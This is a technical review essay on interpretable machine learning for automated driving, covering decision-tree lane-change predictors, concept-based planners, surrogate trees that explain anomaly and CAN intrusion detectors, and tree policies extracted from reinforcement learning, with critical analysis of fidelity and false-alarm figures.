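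Gallitz, De Candido and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Feature Generation using Deep Neural Networks*, had a neural network help with the search. As De Candido summarises the method, heat maps of the network's inputs guide the extraction of features, which then enrich the dataset for other models. The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Gallitz, Botsch and Utschick, in *Validation by Design*, a 2020 poster named after the project, use this rule:

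Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ + β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁻ₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i in the lower layer to neuron j. The plus and minus signs separate contributions that raise neuron j's input from those that lower it. Normally α and β sum to 1, which keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives +0.6 from sideways speed, +0.2 from sideways acceleration and −0.2 from the gap ahead. With α = 2 and β = −1, sideways speed gets 2 × 0.6/0.8 = 1.5, sideways acceleration gets 0.5 and the gap gets −1. These add up to the neuron's relevance of 1. Computing these values over a whole recording shows which attributes mattered and when.

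Convolutional networks suit this search because their filters compute weighted sums of a few consecutive values. Signal engineers have long used this operation, which they call a finite impulse response filter, and can often tell what a filter does from its weights. For example, five equal weights smooth a signal, and the pair −1 and +1 measures how fast it changes.

A heat map is a post-hoc explanation and may misrepresent the network. That matters less here than usual because the engineer uses the heat map to choose features before building the predictor. If the map highlights the wrong stretch of a signal, the result is a weak feature and a less accurate tree, but the tree's path still shows exactly how it reached its prediction.

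### A small tree for each stretch of time

The signs of a lane change depend on how soon it will happen. Several seconds ahead, a car may still be driving straight, and the only clue is that it is catching up with a lorry while the left lane moves faster. Just before the crossing, the car's own movement shows that it is changing lanes. A single decision tree that covered both situations would have to be large.

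The team therefore used a mixture of experts, a design in which several models each handle part of the problem and another component chooses between them. The poster describes a version with experts for different prediction horizons. It works in four steps:

1. A regressor, which is a model that outputs a number instead of a class, estimates how many seconds remain until the lane change.
2. The program selects the expert for that stretch of time.
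3. The expert, typically a small decision tree, answers "left change", "right change" or "no change".
4. The program accepts a new answer only after a set number of identical decisions in a row.

The early experts mainly use the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, and the late ones mainly use acceleration. In the poster's example, a car is behind a slow vehicle and traffic in the left lane is fast. The regressor correctly selects an early expert, which predicts that the car will change to the left lane once the vehicle now in that lane has passed. The autoencoder detector could not have produced this explanation, because its only inputs were the observed car's own movements.

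The regressor has to estimate the time to a lane change before anything has established that there will be one. If it estimates one second for a car that is five seconds away from changing lanes, the late expert detects no sideways movement and outputs "no change". Every test in that expert's tree may be sensible, so an engineer who reads only that tree will not find the fault. The regressor therefore has to be readable too, so the design uses a regression tree, which has the same kind of yes/no tests but a number at the end of each path.

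### No false alarms, but later warnings

The team trained the predictor on 4,644 recordings from highD, used 1,347 for validation and tested it on 627, with equal numbers of left changes, right changes and lane keeping in each set. The poster compares it with three opaque networks. The prediction time is the average time before the crossing at which the answer stops changing.

| Model | False alarms | Mean reliable prediction time |
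| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 62 | 3.89 s |
| GRU | 95 | 3.91 s |
| LSTM | 103 | 3.84 s |
| Mixture of experts | 0 | 3.44 s |

The mixture of experts predicts lane changes 0.40 to 0.47 seconds later than the networks, and a car at 110 km/h travels 12 to 14 metres in that time. The poster calls the model's prediction time competitive. That seems fair if the result of zero false alarms holds up, because a car that brakes for lane changes that don't happen is unpleasant to ride in and may surprise the driver behind.

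The predictor's result of zero false alarms is less conclusive than it looks, because only 209 of the test recordings show lane keeping. If the predictor raised a false alarm in 1.4% of such recordings, it would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in all 209. The networks' counts are also hard to convert to rates, because one recording can probably produce several false alarms. The scale on the poster's chart of false alarms runs to 1,500, far more than the number of test recordings.

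The poster also doesn't report how many lane changes each model missed, which is a bigger gap. A predictor can avoid false alarms by rarely predicting lane changes, and the average prediction time wouldn't reveal this if it covers only the lane changes the model caught. One would expect a more cautious model to warn later on average and raise no false alarms, whether or not it is better.

### Waiting for several identical decisions

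Part of the difference may come from the last of the four steps, which is unrelated to interpretability. In this step, the program requires n identical decisions in a row. A single stray decision is enough to cause a false alarm when n = 1, but the model has to make the same mistake five times in a row when n = 5.

Successive inputs are nearly identical, so a model that is wrong now will probably still be wrong 0.04 seconds later. This makes three mistakes in a row far more likely than if mistakes were independent, in which case a 1% error rate per time step would give a one-in-a-million chance. Raising n therefore removes brief mistakes but has little effect on long ones.

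Waiting for n matching predictions can make the reliable prediction start later or earlier. At 25 steps a second, the wait adds (n − 1) × 0.04 seconds, or 0.16 seconds for n = 5. But it can also filter out stray predictions that would otherwise delay the reliable one. Suppose a model predicts "left change" from 4.00 seconds before the crossing onwards, except for one stray "no change" at 2.00 seconds. With n = 1, the reliable prediction begins only after the stray one, at 1.96 seconds. With n = 5, and a program that keeps its old output until five new predictions agree, it begins at 3.84 seconds because the program ignores the stray prediction. Once n is large enough to remove the flickers, raising it further only delays the warning.

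This makes the comparison in the table hard to judge. The mixture of experts predicts 0.47 seconds later than the GRU, or about twelve time steps. If the GRU's predictions are otherwise steady, an engineer could make it wait for twelve more identical decisions and still get a warning about as early as with the mixture of experts. The readable mixture of experts would have a real advantage in detection if many of the GRU's 95 false alarms remained after this change, but none if they all disappeared. Settling the matter would take a plot of false alarms against prediction time. The poster plots false alarms against n for all four models, but the table gives no value of n.

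The same uncertainty affects the use of the mixture of experts as a safety monitor. An engineer could run it next to the GRU and raise an alarm whenever it predicts a lane change and the GRU does not. Few of those alarms should be false, a clear improvement on the autoencoder detector. However, the mixture of experts usually predicts a lane change later than the GRU does, so it would help only with lane changes that the GRU misses entirely or predicts at first and then stops predicting. The table doesn't show how many such lane changes there are.

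### Templates and constrained weights

*Interpretable Early Prediction of Lane Changes Using a Constrained Neural Network Architecture* (Gallitz, De Candido et al., 2021) again uses a neural network for the prediction, but restricts it in two ways. The network relies on interpretable templates, and its weights must satisfy constraints during training. Automatically generated rule sets describe each template and distinguish it from the others.

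A template is a typical pattern that a model can compare with its input. Weights are the numbers by which a network multiplies its signals, and training can normally set them to any value. A designer can forbid negative weights, fix some at zero so that certain signals cannot affect certain outputs, or require a group of weights to add up to 1. The following invented network has no negative weights and three templates, and it scores how well the input matches each template from 0 to 1.

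| Template | Match | Weight for "left change" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow vehicle ahead, left lane free | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Drifting towards the left marking | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Following steadily | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | | | 1.9 |

The network predicts a left change if the scores for "right change" and "no change" are both below 1.9. The first template supplies 84% of the left-change score, so the main reason for the prediction is the slow vehicle ahead rather than the car's own movement.

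Without the ban on negative weights, training could give the second template a weight of −1 and compensate with a larger weight on the first. The network might be just as accurate on the training data, but drifting to the left would count as evidence against a left change. With the ban, an engineer knows without any test drives that a closer match with any template can never lower the score for a left change. This kind of guarantee addresses the poster's question of how to ensure foreseeable behaviour "even before delivery".

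The templates still need meaningful names, which rule sets can supply. One common way to generate the rules is to label every recorded window with its best-matching template and then grow a decision tree that predicts this label from the input attributes. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. For the first template, a rule might be that the vehicle ahead is less than 40 m away, the gap is closing at more than 3 m/s and the left lane is empty for 50 m behind. If the tree classifies the windows almost without error, the templates stand for different traffic situations. If it often misclassifies windows of one template as another, one of the two may be unnecessary, or the attributes may not capture the difference.

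Such rules are a surrogate for the matching, so engineers have to measure how faithfully they reproduce it. The mixture of experts needs no surrogate, because its decisions come directly from its trees.

Gallitz and colleagues used a public dataset to compare the constrained network with recurrent networks from earlier publications. They report that it significantly increased the maximum prediction time and kept false alarm rates low. On the poster, the readable model had warned later than the opaque ones, so this result is encouraging evidence that restricting a network need not delay its warnings. A maximum is weaker evidence than an average, though, because it may reflect a few favourable cases and depends on how much driving the recordings include before each lane change. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, for example, sets the maximum prediction time before cutting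 the highD trajectories into samples.

### Choosing the templates and time segments

These restrictions let an engineer trace a wrong prediction to its source. In the mixture of experts, that source is either a test in one expert's tree or the regressor that selected the expert. De Candido considers it an advantage that engineers can validate the driving function directly, without a separate explanation method.

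But an engineer can follow every step of the network's computation and still not notice that a template is missing. Suppose all the templates for left changes describe a car stuck behind a slower one. A car on a slip road that is about to end also has to move left, even if the road ahead is empty. None of the templates would match it well, but the network would still output the prediction with the highest score. As with the three autoencoders, designers could add an "unknown" output, here for inputs that match no template well enough.

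The time segments are also a design choice. A driver who changes lanes abruptly may go from driving straight to crossing the marking within two seconds, without showing the signs that an early expert detects. A hesitant driver may drift towards the marking and stay there. If the boundaries between the experts suit the average driver in highD, the predictor may use the wrong expert for both drivers.

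Choosing the patterns by data mining avoids some of this guesswork. *Interpretable Classifiers Based on Time-Series Motifs for Lane Change Prediction* (2023) uses a mixture of experts with k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new input with stored examples and adopt the most common answer among the k closest. The stored examples are a small set of motifs that an algorithm selected as typical driving, so an engineer can look up the recorded driving behind any prediction. The classifiers performed comparably to common opaque models. However, because the algorithm selects typical behaviour, the motifs will still leave out manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings.

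### A driving planner that acts through named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have since applied a similar restriction to a planner, the component that decides how the car itself should drive. They published their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature* in September 2026. According to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), CW-Net translates the planner's internal processing into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

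Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, describes the design in more detail in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. The last stage of the planner receives only the concepts and chooses the car's action from them, and a display shows the active concepts to the person in the car. The explanation is therefore part of the computation, unlike a sentence that a language model writes about the planner afterwards. In the team's comparison, CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%.

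Only the last stage is readable in this way. A deep network still works out from the sensor data whether the car is "close to cyclist", whereas a decision tree starts from quantities such as distance and speed. Models that decide through concepts also have a known weakness called information leakage, described in an MIT News article on another concept-based method. Because training rewards performance, the model may use information that the named concepts are not supposed to carry. A person would see little difference between concept scores of 0.60 and 0.62, but a later stage could respond to it. Engineers can test for this by setting a concept's score by hand and checking whether the car's plan changes as the concept's name would suggest.

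The CW-Net team also tested whether explanations help people, which the poster's false alarm counts and prediction times do not measure. Safety drivers on a private track predicted the car's behaviour more accurately when they had the explanations, and Zewe reports similar results from a larger simulation study with non-experts. The team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. It deliberately used an older, experimental planner with known gaps for these trials, so the results show that explanations help with a flawed planner. They may help less with one that seldom makes mistakes.

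In one of the two cases Tomov describes, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, which helped the team resolve the problem.

In the other case, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but CW-Net showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The safety driver therefore became more careful around the cyclist. Later analysis confirmed that a separate safety backup system had applied the brakes. In doer/checker terms, the checker had compensated for a failure of the doer. Anyone who judged the car by its behaviour alone would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists.

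## Explaining an anomaly detector with a decision tree trained to imitate it

The lane-change predictors described so far were readable by design. That does not help an engineer who already has an opaque anomaly detector and wants to know why it raises alarms. One remedy is to leave the detector unchanged and train a decision tree as a surrogate for it. (Engineers can also train trees to copy a driving policy, or on a driving function's recorded failures, but those are different tasks.)

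For an autoencoder that monitors one-second windows of motorway driving, the procedure would be:

1. Run the detector on many recordings and label each window "alarm" or "normal", depending on whether its reconstruction error exceeds the threshold.
2. Summarise each window in a few quantities that engineers understand, such as the highest sideways speed and the smallest gap to the car ahead.
3. Train a decision tree of limited depth to predict the labels from these quantities.
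4. Compare the tree's answers with the detector's on recordings that played no part in training.
5. Read the paths that end in "alarm".

One path through the tree might be "sideways speed above 0.9 m/s and braking harder than 4 m/s²", which an engineer would recognise as an evasive manoeuvre. Another might be "gap to the car ahead below 0 m", which is impossible and points to a fault in the tracking software. Two data windows that follow these different paths could have the same reconstruction error.

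Step 3 is difficult because alarms are rare. If the detector flags 100 of 10,000 windows, a tree that makes no tests and labels every window normal agrees with it on 99% of them. A shallow tree might isolate a group of windows in which 30% are alarms, thirty times the usual share, and still label the group "normal" because most of its windows are. Engineers can counter this by weighting alarms more heavily in training. If each alarm has a weight of 99, the two classes count equally and the group is labeled "alarm". The tree then reproduces more of the detector's alarms, but also flags more windows that the detector did not.

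### A tree for tax outliers

In *Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method*, Savić, Atanasijević and colleagues (2021) fitted a tree to an autoencoder's outliers in this way. They looked for suspicious businesses in 13 months of Serbian income tax declarations, which covered 159,744 businesses with fewer than ten employees and 18,611 larger ones. They described each business by 224 attributes, such as its average salary in a given month.

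They had no list of known tax evaders, so they trained the autoencoder on businesses that were probably honest, those whose taxes and contributions exceeded 30% of the gross income they paid out. They set the threshold at the highest reconstruction error in this training group. The autoencoder flagged 155 of the small businesses and 137 of the larger ones. As a check, they also ran a clustering method, which groups similar businesses and looks for small, remote groups. It flagged more businesses than the autoencoder, including 98.7% of the small businesses the autoencoder had flagged and over 90% of the larger ones.

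Savić and colleagues then trained a decision tree for each group to separate the outliers from the other businesses. They did not limit the trees' depth, and they considered a tree a reliable surrogate only if it classified every training example correctly. Both trees did, and the researchers conclude that the trees can explain the outliers without error.

This requirement is easy to meet and proves very little. Without a depth limit, the training program keeps splitting until every group is pure. It can always get there unless two businesses with identical attributes have different labels, and an autoencoder gives identical inputs identical errors. The tree would therefore have scored 100% whatever the autoencoder had learned. It would almost certainly have scored 100% even if somebody had handed out the 155 outlier labels at random. (A tree that flagged nobody would have scored 99.9%.)

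The published attribute rankings give some reason to suspect overfitting. For the small businesses, the ten most important attributes account for only about 70% of the tree's total importance, so the tree needs more than ten tests to separate 155 businesses from the rest. Four of those ten attributes measure how much of the payroll goes to very high salaries, each in a different month. Savić and colleagues suggest that the method has probably picked up irregular months. The measure may instead change little from month to month, with the tree using whichever month happens to split off the last few businesses. Testing the tree on businesses left out of its training would help distinguish between these explanations.

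Perfect training accuracy makes more sense if the tree only has to describe outliers that the detector has already found. A tax inspector with 155 flagged files wants a reason for each, and the tree provides none for a file it classifies as normal. But a car's monitor keeps receiving new windows, and a path that fits a single training window provides no information about them.

### Testing the imitation on new data

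*On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2021) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which cover only the samples at hand, from predictive ones, which also hold for new samples. Its program, PROTEUS, produces predictive explanations for any anomaly detector. It makes extra examples by adding small random changes to each anomaly and keeping the variants that the detector still flags. It then selects at most ten attributes, trains many candidate surrogates on them, and keeps the one that best reproduces the detector's labels on data left out of training.

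Two of its precautions matter for driving data too. PROTEUS never puts an anomaly in the training data and a variant of it in the test data, because the surrogate would then be tested on a near copy of a training example. Overlapping windows from one recording cause the same problem in driving data. PROTEUS also adjusts its estimate of how well the best of several hundred candidates will perform, because the chosen one tends to look better than it is. In the experiments, leaving out this correction raised the total squared difference between estimated and actual performance from 0.05 to 0.88.

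Myrtakis and colleagues tested PROTEUS with three detectors, on synthetic data and on three real datasets, two medical and one from radar. Here AUROC measures how well the surrogate separates the samples that the detector flagged from the rest. It was at least 0.96 on the synthetic data and at least 0.80 on heart-rhythm data with 2,570 attributes, 90% of them random noise. These are good results, but AUROC does not measure how many of the detector's alarms the surrogate would reproduce at a particular threshold.

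They also checked which was right when the surrogate and the detector disagreed. Samples flagged only by the detector were normal in about half the cases, and samples flagged only by the surrogate were real anomalies in about 18%. An engineer who let such a surrogate cancel the detector's alarms would therefore miss roughly one real anomaly for every false alarm avoided.

PROTEUS gives up some readability for this, because its surrogates are support vector machines, random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, none of which produces a single path of tests that an engineer could read as a rule. The engineer instead gets a list of up to ten attributes and a chart of how extreme the sample is on each.

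DTOR (Decision Tree Outlier Regressor), published in 2024, also uses a single tree, but it is a regression tree fitted to the anomaly score itself. Myrtakis and colleagues had suggested learning from scores as future work. DTOR explains a sample with the rule given by its path through the tree, so the rule always applies to that sample. In DTOR's published tests, its explanations were about as good as those of Anchors and took less time to compute. Anchors is an established method that searches for a rule under which a model nearly always gives the same answer.

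The score contains information that a yes/no label discards. With an alarm threshold of 0.005, errors of 0.006 and 0.270 both become "alarm", though the second window is far stranger. But a regression tree mainly fits large differences in score. Separating an error of 0.004 from one of 0.006 improves its fit by almost nothing, even though that difference determines whether the alarm goes off. A regression tree can predict the scores closely and still be wrong about many alarms, so engineers also need to count the alarms it reproduces.

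### How 99% agreement can hide missed alarms

Fidelity is the usual measure of a surrogate, and for rare alarms it is misleading. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 windows, and a tree copies 60 of those alarms and adds 40 of its own:

| | Tree: alarm | Tree: normal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector: alarm | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Detector: normal | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

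The tree and the detector agree on 60 + 9,860 = 9,920 windows, a fidelity of 99.2%. But the tree misses 40% of the detector's alarms, and 40% of the tree's alarms are for windows the detector does not flag. A tree that never raised an alarm would have a fidelity of 99.0%, only 0.2 percentage points lower.

Fidelity also does not show which alarms the tree misses. If 50 of the detector's 100 alarms are real anomalies, the tree may keep all 50 or as few as 10.

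Calculating fidelity separately for each path is helpful. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines the fidelity at a leaf, where a path ends, as the estimated probability that the complex model gives the same answer as the tree for inputs that arrive there. In the example, it is 60% for windows that the tree flags and 99.6% for the others. A display could show this figure next to each explanation, so that an engineer knows how far to trust it. The share of alarms that the tree reproduces is still needed, because a tree could have an alarm path with 100% fidelity and still miss most alarms.

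### A tree with one test

Fu's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, shows the same problem in data from a real car. A car's control units exchange messages over a shared network called CAN (Controller Area Network), which does not check who sent them. Fu trained a CNN to detect attacks in windows of 64 messages. The CNN learned from labelled attacks, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but the method for explaining it is the same.

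Fu used a program called TRUSTEE, which trains decision trees on a model's answers, looks for one that stays much the same when the training sample changes, and then prunes it. The trees received 295 summary values for each window, such as the shortest time between two messages of the same kind. Fu compared the trees with the CNN on 10,000 test windows:

| | CNN | Full tree | Pruned tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
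| Size | – | 95 nodes | 3 nodes |
| Fidelity to the CNN | – | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| CNN alarms missed | – | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Real attacks detected | 75.1% | 63.1% | 52.6% |
| False alarm rate | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The pruned tree has a single test, which checks whether two messages with the same identifier, on the same part of the network, are at most 3.41 milliseconds apart. Control units send many messages at regular intervals, so an attacker who inserts extra ones shortens the gap. The rule is easy to understand and reproduces 96.1% of the CNN's answers, but it misses a third of the CNN's alarms.

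The tree misses about a third of the alarms, mostly for two types of attack. It misses all 141 alarms for attacks that misuse the car's diagnostic protocol and 158 of 192 for messages with random content. It reproduces all 238 alarms for attacks that flood the network and all but 18 of the 452 for attacks that resend recorded messages. An engineer who relied on the pruned tree would conclude that the CNN cannot detect diagnostic attacks, although the CNN detects 99.5% of them.

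The full tree shows how the CNN may do this. Its next test is whether the window contains any message from interface 9, one of ten CAN connections in the car. Of the 147 test windows that this rule flagged, 140 were diagnostic attacks. Fu suspects a shortcut, because traffic on interface 9 often accompanies a diagnostic attack in this dataset but may not in another car, or even in another recording of the same car. This is the most useful finding in the thesis, because the detection rate alone suggests that the CNN handles diagnostic attacks almost perfectly. The pruned tree has higher fidelity and is far easier to read, but pruning removed the rule that revealed the possible shortcut.

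### The same answers for different reasons

A surrogate can also reproduce a detector's alarms by testing the wrong feature. Suppose an autoencoder flags cars because of their sideways speed, and in the recordings nearly every car that moves sideways fast is also close to a lane marking. A tree that tests only the distance to the marking would reproduce almost all the alarms on ordinary roads, but it would give engineers the wrong reason for each of them. At roadworks with narrow lanes, where cars drive close to the markings without moving sideways, the tree would also raise alarms that the autoencoder does not.

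Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement in outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in the decision process. Internal fidelity is much harder to measure. One method ranks the attributes by importance in each model and compares the rankings, for example with Kendall's τ. This is the share of attribute pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order, so τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

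Fu made a similar comparison with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a post-hoc method that divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP estimates how much the output changes when an attribute becomes known, averaged over all possible orders of the attributes. Suppose a detector's score is 0 without any information, 4 with sideways speed alone, 2 with distance alone and 10 with both. Sideways speed adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. Distance adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4, and the two shares add up to 10. In one window with resent messages, the CNN's raw score was 9.4 points above its average for harmless traffic, and SHAP attributed 8.3 of those points to the time between messages of the same kind.

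Fu applied SHAP to the windows at the end of each main path to check whether the CNN relied on the attribute that the tree tested. Of the CNN's 82 attributes, the time between messages ranked first for both leaves of the pruned tree. Interface 9 ranked first for the windows that its own rule flagged, but 73rd for those that the timing rule flagged. Fu concludes that both rules reflect how the CNN works and are not artefacts of the tree.

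This is good evidence that the tree identifies the right attributes, but weaker evidence that it uses them as the CNN does. In one attack that the CNN missed, a shorter than average gap between messages lowered the score, though the tree treats short gaps only as a sign of attack. The effect of timing must therefore depend on something else in the window, a dependence that a single cut-off cannot express. SHAP's results are also estimates, so a more direct test, which Fu proposes as future work, would be to retrain the CNN without interface 9 and see whether it still detects diagnostic attacks.

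### Beside the detector or in its place

Bonasera and Carrizosa argue that extracted rules should be tested for fidelity to the model if they are meant to explain its individual answers, and for accuracy on new data if they are meant to replace it.

With the pruned tree beside the CNN, the car would detect as many attacks as before, but Fu's results show that the tree could explain only 720 of the CNN's 1,096 alarms on the test windows. The tree classifies the other 376 windows as harmless, so the program should report that it has no explanation for them. Engineers could not dismiss these alarms as the CNN's mistakes, because about four in five were real attacks.

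If the tree replaced the CNN, the monitor would need hardly any computing power. It would detect 52.6% of attacks instead of 75.1%, with a false alarm rate of 0.3% instead of 1.0%. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much detection is lost by using a readable model, because Fu could also have lowered the CNN's false alarm rate by raising its threshold, and the CNN would then have detected fewer attacks. A fair comparison would use equal false alarm rates.

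For safety monitors, it seems better to keep the detector and use the tree offline unless the tree reproduces nearly all the alarms that matter. An engineer can then use a larger tree, since nobody has to read it while driving, and can do more with it than read the path behind one decision. For instance, State and colleagues' program REASONX computes how an input would have to change for the tree to give a different answer. An engineer could use it to find how much more slowly a car would have had to drift to avoid an alarm. The result is exact for the tree, but its accuracy for the detector depends on how closely the tree imitates the detector.

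### Autoencoders made of trees

The question of fidelity does not arise if the autoencoder itself consists of decision trees. *Autoencoder Trees* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2014), one of the earliest versions, uses one tree to compress the input and another to rebuild it. Its reconstructions of handwritten digits and news texts compared well with those of ordinary autoencoders. But these are "soft" trees, in which an input follows every branch to a different degree and the output is a weighted average of all the leaves, so there is no single path to read.

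Aguilar and others later designed a tree-based autoencoder to be interpretable and used it for anomaly detection. *OF-AE* (2023) proposes another tree-based autoencoder and lists theirs among the main types. *An explainable autoencoder integrating regression and classification trees for anomaly detection* extends the idea to data that mix numbers with categories, such as speed with vehicle type, and produces readable explanations of outlier scores.

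One way to build such a model is to grow one tree per attribute, which predicts that attribute from the others. An alarm could then read: "Cars this far from the marking, with this little sideways acceleration, normally drift at less than 0.2 m/s, but this one drifts at 0.7 m/s." This is more informative than a surrogate's path because it includes the value the model predicted. But a monitor with dozens of attributes would need dozens of trees, and an engineer might have to read several of them to understand one alarm. These designs come from general data analysis, and the mixed-data version, for example, is aimed at fields such as medicine and finance.

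### How close the vehicle evidence comes

No published study appears to have trained a decision tree to imitate an autoencoder that monitors a learned driving function and then measured how many of the autoencoder's alarms the tree reproduces. The evidence from vehicles covers only parts of this combination.

*AnoMili* (2022) comes closest in method, but it protects the data bus of a military aircraft. An autoencoder flags anomalous messages, and for each flagged message the system trains a new tree on labels derived from the autoencoder's scores. Such a local surrogate only has to imitate the autoencoder around one message, which is easier than imitating it everywhere. But the engineer gets a new tree with each alarm and never sees the detector's general rules. AnoMili generates its trees with CatBoost, which normally adds up the outputs of many trees, so a single path is only part of the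 explanation.

The next system is closer to driving but does not use a decision tree. *A Real-time Explainable Anomaly Detection System for Connected Vehicles*, a 2022 conference paper by Nguyen, Nguyen and Chacko, describes REXAD, an autoencoder trained on nearly 12 hours of simulated driving. It monitors speed, steering and the distance to the right-hand side of the road. When the total reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, REXAD reports which signals have errors above their own thresholds, and by how much.

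Nguyen and colleagues staged 16 attacks on the steering signal, and REXAD eventually detected all of them, with an average AUROC of 0.95. It took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to detect attacks that changed the steering gradually. The false alarm rate could be a serious problem, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of the errors on training data, so about 1% of normal inputs would exceed it. The simulator produces 100 records a second, which would mean one false alarm per second on average, though many would occur in clusters.

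One of the attacks also shows the limits of explaining an alarm by naming signals. The steering and the distance to the side of the road both had high errors, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an investigator could start with the distance. But the attacker had manipulated the steering, and the distance changed only because the car was leaving its path. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that REXAD cannot identify a general characteristic that makes an input anomalous. A surrogate tree trained on REXAD's alarms might identify one, such as steering that moves steadily in one direction for half a second.

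De Candido's dissertation applies decision trees to a learned driving function for a different purpose, to find out how much information the internal features of neural networks contain. De Candido trained ten networks to predict lane changes from two-second windows of highD recordings. The seven possible outputs were lane keeping and a lane change to either side at one of three distances in time. De Candido then replaced each network's final step with a decision tree trained on the values from its second-to-last layer.

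The trees were 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the networks and made 16% to 47% more errors. The most accurate network, a GRU, reached 92.5% accuracy, and the tree that imitated it reached 90.6%. As in the tax study, the trees grew until they fitted the training data perfectly. De Candido suspects overfitting, but found no significant improvement from limiting the trees' depth or the size of their groups.

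These trees were trained on the correct answers, not the networks' answers, so they are not surrogates, and De Candido does not report how often their outputs matched the networks'. They would not make good explanations either, because each test is on the output of an artificial neuron rather than on the traffic.

A nearest-neighbour classifier that used the five most similar training windows did better. With the GRU's features it reached 92.8%, slightly more than the GRU itself, and an engineer could look up the five recordings it used for each prediction.

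## Decision trees that imitate the driving policy

A decision tree can also copy the driving function itself and choose the car's manoeuvres. A computer can check a tree's answer for every possible input, which is much harder with a neural network. In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) used this to prove that a learned overtaking policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) avoids all crashes under simplified assumptions about how cars move. Plinge, Kontes and colleagues (2024) describe the method, SafeVIPER, at more length in *Safe and Reliable AI for Autonomous Systems*, a chapter of *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Mutschler, Münzenmayer and colleagues, 2024).

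The test scenario has three cars in the right lane of a motorway, with the slowest in front and the fastest, the automated car, at the back. The middle car may pull out at any moment to overtake the leader, so the automated car has to pass both or wait.

The tree imitates a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions in a simulator and is adjusted to collect as much reward as possible. The team changed the training so that the network also had to keep a safe distance from other cars.

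### Learning from the states the tree reaches

Copying the network by fitting a tree to recordings of its driving tends to fail. Suppose the network always changes lanes 50 m behind a slow car. If the tree reacts late and ends up 20 m behind, it has no training example for that situation, so small mistakes lead to larger ones.

SafeVIPER builds on VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER repeats four steps:

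1. Let the current policy drive in the simulator and record the states it reaches. The teacher drives in the first round, and the newest tree drives in every later round.
2. Look up the teacher's action for each recorded state, and add these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the whole collection, favouring states in which a mistake is costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

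After the last round, the program keeps the best tree. The first two steps come from an older algorithm, DAgger, and the third is VIPER's addition. The chance of drawing a state s is proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher drives on from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if the car first takes action a and the teacher then continues. On an empty road, V might be 100 and the worst action might still lead to 98, which gives a weight of 2. With another car alongside, the values might be 95 and 5. The second state then has a weight of 90 and is 45 times as likely to enter the sample.

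The weighting keeps trees small because the tree doesn't need tests for states where any action will do. In the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree trained with DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, while one trained with VIPER needed 769. For networks that output only action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability, so the weight is high where the network gives some action a probability near zero. This is a less direct measure of how bad a mistake would be.

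SafeVIPER makes three changes for safety. It separately stores the drives in which a tree broke a safety constraint and adds them to the training data for later trees. A new tree becomes a candidate only if it passes a test without breaking a constraint. Finally, SafeVIPER picks the candidate with the highest reward after subtracting a large penalty for any violation.

### A tree with 27 tests

Plinge and colleagues print one complete tree. It has 27 tests and 28 leaves, with at most five tests on any path. Its five inputs are the automated car's speed and the distance and relative speed of each of the other two cars. The output is one of five actions (brake, accelerate, change left, change right or do nothing).

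On one path, both other cars are slower than the automated car, or only a few metres per second faster, and the nearer one is more than 43 m ahead. The last test is whether the farther car's distance is at most −0.753 m, meaning it is behind. If so, the automated car accelerates. Otherwise, it changes to the left lane. Plinge and colleagues explain that if the faster car is already behind, the automated car has presumably moved to the left lane and has a clear road. If both cars are ahead, moving left signals that the automated car intends to overtake, and the others can be expected to cooperate.

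The explanation is sensible, but the reader supplies part of it. None of the 27 tests checks which lane any car is in, so the tree accelerates in that situation whether or not the automated car has changed lanes. The exact cut-off also matters less than it seems to. The nearer car is more than 43 m away, so the farther one must be too, and any cut-off between −43 m and 43 m would give the same answers. An engineer can work this out from the printed tree in a minute or two, although it isn't obvious from the path alone.

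### Crashes and lost performance

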